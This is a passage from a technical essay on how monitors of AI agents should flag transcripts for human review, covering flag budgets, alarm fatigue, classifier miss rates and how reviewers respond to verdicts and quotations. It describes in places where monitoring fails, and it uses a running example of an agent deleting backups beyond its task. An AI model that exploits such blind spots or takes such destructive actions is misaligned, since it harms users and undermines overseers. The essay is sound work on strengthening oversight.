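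Good transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to one, so for half of its flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good transcript in 1,100.

Computer security teams have struggled with this for decades. In one large security operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*).

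A monitor can be very useful even if only 8% of its flags are correct. Reading 109 transcripts to find nine of the ten bad ones is far better than reading 10,000, provided that reviewers read the hundredth flagged transcript as carefully as the first.

### Moving the threshold

Most monitors give each transcript a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. The table applies the standard model from signal detection theory to the monitor in the example. In this model, good and bad transcripts have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width.

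| Good transcripts wrongly flagged | Bad transcripts caught | Flags per day | Correct flags | Bad transcripts missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 509 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 90% | 109 | 8% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 17 | 41% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 6 | 82% | 5.4 |

As the number of flags rises, each additional bad transcript takes more reviews to catch. Going from 6 flags a day to 17 takes about five more reviews for each additional bad transcript caught. Going from 17 to 109 takes about 45, and going from 109 to 509 takes about 530. At ten minutes each, 530 reviews take nearly 90 hours, which might still be worth it if the fault is a deleted database.

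Designers of alarm systems often choose a low threshold to avoid missing anything critical, as Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk note in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). Experiments suggest that reviewers don't treat every flag alike, which would weaken the case for a low threshold.

### What false alarms and misses do to reviewers

The distinction between compliance with warnings and reliance on their absence grew partly out of an experiment in Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). People made less than optimal use of a warning system whether or not its warnings were valid, and the results hinted that trust in such a system has these two parts. One might then expect false alarms to weaken only compliance, and misses to weaken only reliance.

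Dixon and colleagues tested this on 32 students who used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. The students pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

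False alarms weakened students' compliance, but misses did not. After a true alarm, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds on average, and those whose alarm often missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds of students with no alarm.

False alarms weakened reliance too. The alarm that sounded falsely never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But they steered worse during the silence than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss, so false alarms damage their trust in the whole system more.

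This doesn't mean that misses do less harm than false alarms when a monitor checks AI systems. Students whose alarm missed failures caught 95% of them anyway, because they had only one gauge to watch and the screen flashed red after every mistake. Nobody can watch 10,000 transcripts that way, and reviewers seldom learn what a monitor missed. Each group also had only about eight students.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

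That experiment took less than an hour, but hospital staff work among alarms for years. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% false.

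Even the correct alarms often required no action from staff. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* defines a nonactionable alarm as one that is right about the patient's condition but doesn't call for intervention. AI flags can be nonactionable too. For example, a monitor may correctly report that an agent tried a nonexistent command, even though the agent noticed the mistake and used the right command a step later.

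Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how staff responded to them. They do describe a patient who died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Broader evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker than the alarm counts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed, and in some hospitals staff deliberately switched alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10.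 That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and it can't show that the number of alerts caused the additional overrides, because busy wards may produce more of both.

The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes. Clinicians may have too much work to assess each alert, or they may become insensitive to an alert they have seen many times. Limiting the total number of flags would help with the first problem, and merging repeated flags would help with the second.

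Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded security analysts suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. A team that raises more flags than it can read therefore still leaves some unread, chosen by habit rather than by a policy anyone has examined.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

A graded alarm shows people which warnings deserve attention first. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested "likelihood alarm displays", which show how likely it is that something is wrong. Their participants steered while monitoring a display of four numbers. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

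Wiczorek and colleagues later compared different numbers of grades. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders while an alarm system checked 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. Every version flagged 68 containers and showed a green light for the rest. The versions differed only in how they divided those 68 into grades.

| Version | Colour of flag | Containers flagged | Actually faulty | Containers students acted on |
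|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with three grades of flag and the most with one. The whole improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of faulty containers they missed didn't change reliably. With three grades, about six of the 30 faulty containers were flagged yellow, but students ignored nearly all the yellow flags and seem to have treated them like green ones. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked equally well.

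The students couldn't inspect a container, so they had to act on the colour alone. A reviewer can open a transcript, so a low grade might lead to a quick look instead of no response. But designers should assume that a busy team will leave most of its lowest-grade flags unread.

Extra grades may worsen people's judgments when a detector is very accurate. In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, people searched images of bags with help from a system that used either two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, adding "Warning" and "Possible safe". When the system was 90% accurate, people distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones better with two messages than with four, and with four they did worse than the system would have done alone. At 70% and 80% accuracy, there was no reliable difference. Only six people worked at each accuracy level, so the result supports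 little more than testing a grading scheme before adopting it.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Approving every action of an AI agent is like using a monitor with its threshold set close to zero. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching the default to "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to block an action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the two arrangements.

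Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and still let 110 through. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but stresses the 11% of commands that auto mode would have allowed.

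Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits alarm fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, which could explain part of the drop. The low starting rate is at least as important. Shorter sessions wouldn't have solved the problem, because testers approved more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early on.

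The study is a limited guide to flagging. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. The 89% also has to be weighed against a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Most importantly for a designer, no group saw only the prompts a classifier had flagged as suspicious, so the study shows that people are poor at finding one dangerous command among routine ones, but not how well they would review a short list of likely dangers.

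Users seem to have similar habits in ordinary use. They rejected only 3% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of that gap.

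When Claude presented a plan for approval, by contrast, users rejected 39% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that people review larger units more carefully, but the figures don't establish that:

- Nearly all single commands are harmless, so a 3% rejection rate may be close to correct. A rejection rate isn't a detection rate, and nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans.
- People can reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, which has nothing to do with safety.
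- A plan usually arrives before the work starts and interrupts the user once, whereas permission prompts arrive repeatedly in the middle of it. The number and timing of the interruptions could matter more than their size.

A fair test would show some people a dangerous step within a plan and others the same step in a single prompt, with the same number of interruptions for both groups. Plans would still miss some dangers. The agent deleted the backups at step 63 because the disk filled up, which no plan approved at step 1 would have included.

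### Trading false alarms for misses in two stages

Anthropic had described the classifier's design in March 2026, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, never reach it. For the rest, a fast first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length, but only about actions the first stage flagged.

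| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions, so it removes false alarms and adds misses. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the rates for real actions hold. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and catch nine of the 10 dangerous ones. Both stages together would block 40 harmless actions and catch about eight dangerous ones, raising the share of blocks that are correct from 1% to 17%.

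The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Most blocks also never reach a person. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job, and the software involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for changes to critical infrastructure.

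### A model of limited attention

If reviewers become less reliable as flags accumulate, raising more flags could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions a coding agent might take. A program combining fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions scoring above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

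The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. For review number ℓ, the chance is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is down to 60% by the 45th review and reaches the 20% floor at the 65th.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
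|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the reviewer sees about two-thirds of the actions.

This is a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real people. One author labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so dangerous actions were the majority, unlike in ordinary use. The curve also starts from a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A real team therefore can't use these percentages to set its threshold.

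In the model, escalating everything does harm because low-risk actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. If the reviewer could take the highest-scoring actions first, escalating everything would never reduce the number caught, because the extra actions would go to the end of the queue. An agent waiting for permission can't always wait for a queue to be sorted, but flags on finished transcripts usually can, so a team should sort those before it starts discarding any.

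### Setting a daily flag budget

The following procedure combines these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The example again assumes 10,000 transcripts a day.

1. **Measure how many flags people can review properly.** Time real reviews, including the search for the fault. If two reviewers each have three hours a day and a review takes ten minutes, they can do 36. Reserve six of those for unflagged transcripts chosen at random, which leaves a budget of 30 flags.

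2. **Find the threshold that fits the budget.** For the monitor in the example, 30 flags a day means wrongly flagging about 0.2% of good transcripts and catching 78% of bad ones. About a quarter of the flags will be correct.

3. **Decide whether the remaining misses are acceptable.** Here the monitor misses about two bad transcripts a day. The team could lower the threshold to catch 90%, but reading the resulting 109 flags would take 18 hours a day. Without the extra time, it would probably just move misses from the monitor to the reviewers. A second-stage classifier, flags that are quicker to check, or automatic blocks on the riskiest actions may cost less than more reviewers.

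4. **Grade each flag by how soon someone has to act.** The international standard for medical alarms takes a similar approach. It counts an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a time window set by the alarm's priority, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025).

| Grade | When to use it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The agent is about to do something that nobody can undo | Pause the agent and alert the person on duty |
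| Today | Harm has occurred and someone may still be able to limit it | Review before the end of the day |
| This week | The fault needs repair but can wait | Review in batches, grouped by cause |
| Log only | Nobody needs to act | Raise no flag, but keep the record |

The attempt to delete the backups would be a "Now" flag before step 63 and a "Today" flag afterwards, when an administrator might still recover the files from another copy. Because urgency is different from likelihood, a 5% chance that an agent is about to wipe a database should come before a 60% chance that it has misnamed a file. Within a grade, reviewers can start with the flags that combine the greatest harm with the highest likelihood.

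5. **Remove repeats and faults that correct themselves.** If one broken tool causes 15 flags, reviewers should see one flag with 15 examples. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A short delay could have prevented many of them. Similarly, a monitor could wait a few steps to see whether an agent fixes a minor error, but it should never delay a "Now" flag.

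6. **Plan for busy days.** "Now" flags should always go through, even when the budget is spent, and the others can wait in order of urgency. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a system for submarine crews that holds back low-value alerts when the crew is busy, keeps a record of everything it held back, and regularly makes people review a sample. The proposal is untested, but the record and the sample are sensible protections for any team that lets software decide what people don't see.

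7. **Check the grades every month.** For each grade, record how many flags were correct, how many led to action and how many nobody opened. Move kinds of flag that never lead to action down to the log, and sample the log for serious faults. Watch for drift upwards as well. In the hospital that Drew and colleagues studied, alarms for slow and fast heart rates were silent messages by the manufacturer's default, but the hospital had set them to beep.

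## Deciding what to show beside the flag

A team that can review 30 flags a day still has to decide what each one shows. For the wrong trial size in claim 14 of the blood-pressure report, the editor's screen could show any of four things:

- a verdict, such as "inaccurate"
- a confidence score, such as "85% sure"
- an explanation, such as "the report seems to have swapped two digits"
- the evidence itself, such as the sentence in the trial paper that gives 1,400 patients

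The verdict, score and explanation all push the editor towards the checker's conclusion. The evidence lets the editor judge the claim independently, but only if the editor reads it.

### Verdicts, reasons and quotations

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority judgment counted as the truth.

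An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without the AI, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote.

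The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It got 60.5% of them right, while people's majority answers were right on 71.3%. Leaving those 280 to people and the other 1,638 to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with sentences that people already judged more accurately than it did. They ran ten experiments, each with about 72 people. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine each saw a different form of assistance. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

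| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

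The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy.

Only search results with quotations reliably improved people's accuracy overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but reduced their accuracy so much when it was wrong that the overall gain could have been due to chance. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. With a verdict alone, the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but this doesn't prove that a verdict alone is harmless.

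This over-reliance persisted even though every display warned people in several places that the information could mislead them. It also persisted in a follow-up where people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. There, people who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong.

Whether to show a verdict with its reasoning therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with quotations alone, that display gained about 7 points when the AI was right and lost about 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, it would do better overall only if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The rates come from unusually hard sentences, so the break-even point could be quite different elsewhere. But a monitor whose flags are correct only 8% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, is a poor candidate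 for a display that includes its verdict and reasoning.

Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation experiment with more people per sentence. The majority answer was now right for 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the result may be slightly too high.

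### How the benefit faded

By the third round of experiments, the same pool of people had more practice at checking facts. Their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences without assistance had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing them quotations no longer reliably changed accuracy, and showing evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered it to 70.0%.

An editor who checks medical reports every day is probably more like the practised group, and so might gain little accuracy from quotations and could lose some by reading the checker's conclusions. Quotations may not save time either, since every form of assistance in the second round made people slower. A quotation beside a flag could still save an editor from searching through a long trial paper, but the experiments didn't test that.

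The gains from dividing work between people and AI were also much smaller on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, including Jain, 2026) used 1,886 questions on facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. Sending some questions to people according to confidence raised this to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to confirm the difference.

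There was little to gain, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious problem for a safety team that plans to send people only the transcripts its monitor scores with low confidence.

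Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had answered incorrectly. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It is milder than the problem at DeepMind, where people did worse than they would have alone. People in Xu's study also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

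In another version, the AI broke each question into parts and passed the parts it was least sure of to people. This helped with some factual questions but not with deception. Given a suspicious conversation, the AI broke its topic, such as gardening advice, into parts and left out the question of whether the other AI was being deceptive. A flag that explains a long transcript step by step could fail in the same way, by describing each step accurately but not what the steps achieve together.

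Both studies recruited non-specialists online. Xu and colleagues point out that experts might add much more, especially on questions that need specialist knowledge.

### Evidence that people don't read

DeepMind's experiments always showed the AI's reasoning with quotations, so they can't separate the effects of the two. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied explanations and sources independently. Its 308 participants answered hard questions with two possible answers, helped by AI answers prepared in advance.

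| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The figures in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong without help. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both did little better than people who saw neither.

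People clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Yet when the AI was wrong, adding sources raised their average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Links can therefore reassure people who never open them. Showing the relevant sentence on the screen removes the need to click, although the editor may still skim it.

Some explanations did help people notice errors. In three of the 12 wrong answers, the explanation contradicted the answer. One answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People relied less on answers like these than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. An explanation is therefore safer when it gives figures a reviewer can compare than when it only sounds sensible.

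Highlighting evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. They then asked 63 students to judge answers to mathematics and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the marked facts in colour, and others saw the same answers without colour.

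Highlights cut the average checking time from 62 seconds to 47. With highlights, students accepted 84% of right answers, compared with 79% without them. But they detected only 55% of wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72% without.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right. At these rates, highlights would reduce the right answers that people reject from about 201 to 147, but increase the wrong answers they accept from about 14 to 23. Average accuracy would improve, but a safety team might reasonably refuse to let nine more errors through to save time.

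The experiment is a reason not to colour every phrase in a report that matches a source, because a sentence can quote a trial's enrollment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The experiment doesn't show that highlighting a suspected fault is misleading, since its highlights marked supporting facts.

### Agent records that look reasonable

An agent's record contains a lot of evidence, and the difficulty is choosing which parts to show. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

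In the first study, people supervised the agent on everyday tasks, such as working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with citations, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's result was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. Each display was tested on different tasks, which could explain some of the gap. The list also took longest to review, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two.

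People who approved wrong results often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant said the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they thought of. People can miss a bad step when the plan is sensible, and the flowchart probably made this worse by drawing attention to the plan.

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status remained unknown, or a red cross if the result contradicted it.

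| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people correctly rejected a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people approved a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display but were barely more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the result was right. The study had 12 participants, so all three differences are uncertain.

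The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A real product that took its ticks from the agent would have the same weakness. The ticks should come from a separate check, such as a program that tests whether a file still exists.

Participants particularly valued seeing the agent's assumptions and the information it had failed to find. In the deleted backups case, a line reading "Assumed that this folder held temporary files" would have given the engineer something specific to check. But the study didn't test the list of assumptions separately, and participants' liking it doesn't show that it helps people catch faults.

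### Critiques that invent problems

A model that explains faults may also describe faults that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then rated critiques of it. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage, so its critiques were a form of located flag.

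CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques also contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones.

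CriticGPT's longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. OpenAI could adjust the length but didn't know which balance between real and false bugs would help people most.

CriticGPT's successors face the same choice. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later AI code reviewer that OpenAI put into everyday use. The reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run the code, which helped it find more critical faults with fewer false alarms in OpenAI's tests. The team accepted more missed faults to reduce false alarms further, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

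They propose weighing the value of each comment against its costs. Let p be the chance that a comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the additional damage from a false alarm. The expected value of showing the comment is

pS − V − (1 − p)F.

This is positive when p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F), so a flag that is quicker to check can be worth showing at a lower probability of being correct. Suppose catching the wrong trial size saves 120 minutes of later corrections, and a false alarm does damage worth five minutes. If the editor needs ten minutes to find the right figure in the trial paper, the flag is worth showing when its chance of being correct is more than 12%. If the flag quotes the sentence containing the figure and checking takes one minute, a chance of about 5% is enough.

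Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure is a useful sign, but it isn't the share of correct comments, because a developer may change code that was fine or ignore a real fault. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

Critiques of scientific papers have similar strengths and weaknesses. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants in a trial at a large AI conference said AI reviews caught technical errors that human reviewers had missed. They also complained of nitpicking, factual errors and misreadings.

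A shared critique may also pull reviewers towards the same opinion. In a small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper can't establish a general effect, but a team should check whether reviewers all read the same explanation before counting their agreement as independent confirmation.

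As a precaution, reviewers can judge the material before they see the AI's opinion, as the document-review tool in *DOCUEVAL* (2025) requires. The tool then shows both assessments side by side, with excerpts from the document that support the AI's assessment. For most flags, this would defeat the purpose of flagging, since the reviewer would have to check everything first. It makes more sense for a few high-stakes outputs, such as a report that will decide a patient's dose.

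### A usable flag for the blood-pressure report

A more useful flag than the original banner would appear beside claim 14 and contain six short parts.

| Part | Text beside claim 14 |
|---|---|
| Fault type | Possible factual error: number of patients |
| Location | Claim 14, "4,100" |
| Evidence | Trial paper, Methods: "We randomly assigned 1,400 patients to treatment or placebo." |
| Reason for doubt | 4,100 could be a different count, such as the number of people screened. |
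| Scope | Checked: the eight claims with figures, against the cited papers. Not checked: the other 12 claims, balance and omissions. |
| Action | Compare the figure with the paper. If it is wrong, correct it and recheck anything calculated from it. |

Naming the type of fault helps the editor know which source to open and avoid looking for problems of tone or balance. The wording should stay fairly broad in case the monitor has misidentified the fault. The label "number of patients" is still useful if the error came from an unreliable web page, but "swapped digits" would be wrong. None of the experiments above isolated the effect of naming the fault.

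The best evidence for giving a location comes from airport X-rays, and results for text are mixed.

The experiments by Jain and colleagues and Kim and colleagues give the strongest support to showing the quotation. But a flag is itself a verdict, and DeepMind didn't test a display that combined a verdict with quotations but left out the reasoning. The recommended flag therefore falls between a display that helped and one that caused over-reliance. A program should confirm that the quotation appears word for word in the source, as DeepMind's did, and the editor should be able to see the surrounding paragraph in case it changes the quotation's meaning.

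This flag has no separate explanation because the reviewer can see the problem from the two numbers alone. Other faults need one. If two claims conflict, for example, the flag should come with a sentence explaining how they conflict, using details the reviewer can check.

The flag appears with a reason for doubt instead of a confidence score. Showing scores beside verdicts led to over-reliance at DeepMind, and in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, none of the three ways of displaying uncertainty reliably improved accuracy. A specific alternative may help more because it gives the editor something to look up, unlike "85% sure", but this hasn't been tested. A model may also invent a weak reason for doubt, just as it may invent a fault. The team can still use hidden scores to decide which flags reviewers see first.

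The scope statement names exactly what the checker left out, because general warnings did so little at DeepMind.

The requested action has the least evidence behind it. Telling the editor what to do should discourage them from discarding the report or approving it as soon as the number is fixed, but none of these studies compared flags with and without an instruction. "Compare the figure with the paper" is also safer than "change 4,100 to 1,400", which an editor in a hurry could follow without looking at the source.

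Six parts may be too many for someone who reads 30 flags a day. Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored the two opposing arguments partly because there was so much text. A designer could keep the fault type, location, quotation and action next to the claim, and show the scope statement once at the top of the report.

For the deleted backups, the quoted evidence would be the command at step 63 of the transcript and the earlier step that listed the folder's contents. The action should come first in that flag, since an administrator may have only a short time to recover the files.

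## Testing whether the flags improve judgment

The redesigned flag for claim 14 is better than the banner only if editors make better decisions with it. Measuring the monitor's accuracy isn't enough to test this, because someone still has to act on a correct flag to fix the error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, treats flagging and acting as separate rates. In its main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. When people reviewed only flagged cases, lowering either rate to 60% hurt the system's performance equally.

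A test has to compare reviewers' final decisions with the truth, because asking whether they noticed a fault isn't enough either. In *EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI that scores teaching videos, experts agreed much less with planted errors than with correct AI outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings about equally often, after 21% of planted errors and 17% of correct outputs. Leaving a rating alone may have been the right response to an AI error, so these rates don't show whether the experts ended up with the right answer.

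### Four measures of a reviewer's decisions

That requires a set of outputs whose faults the team already knows. "Faults found" is then the share of those faults that a reviewer corrects, removes or escalates, and "sound content kept" is the share of sound material that survives the review. Calculating both separately for flagged and unflagged outputs gives four measures:

- **Faults found in flagged outputs** falls when reviewers dismiss correct flags or stop after the first fault.
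- **Sound content kept in flagged outputs** falls when they discard too much.
- **Faults found in unflagged outputs** falls when they take the lack of a flag as approval.
- **Sound content kept in unflagged outputs** falls when warnings elsewhere have made them suspicious of everything.

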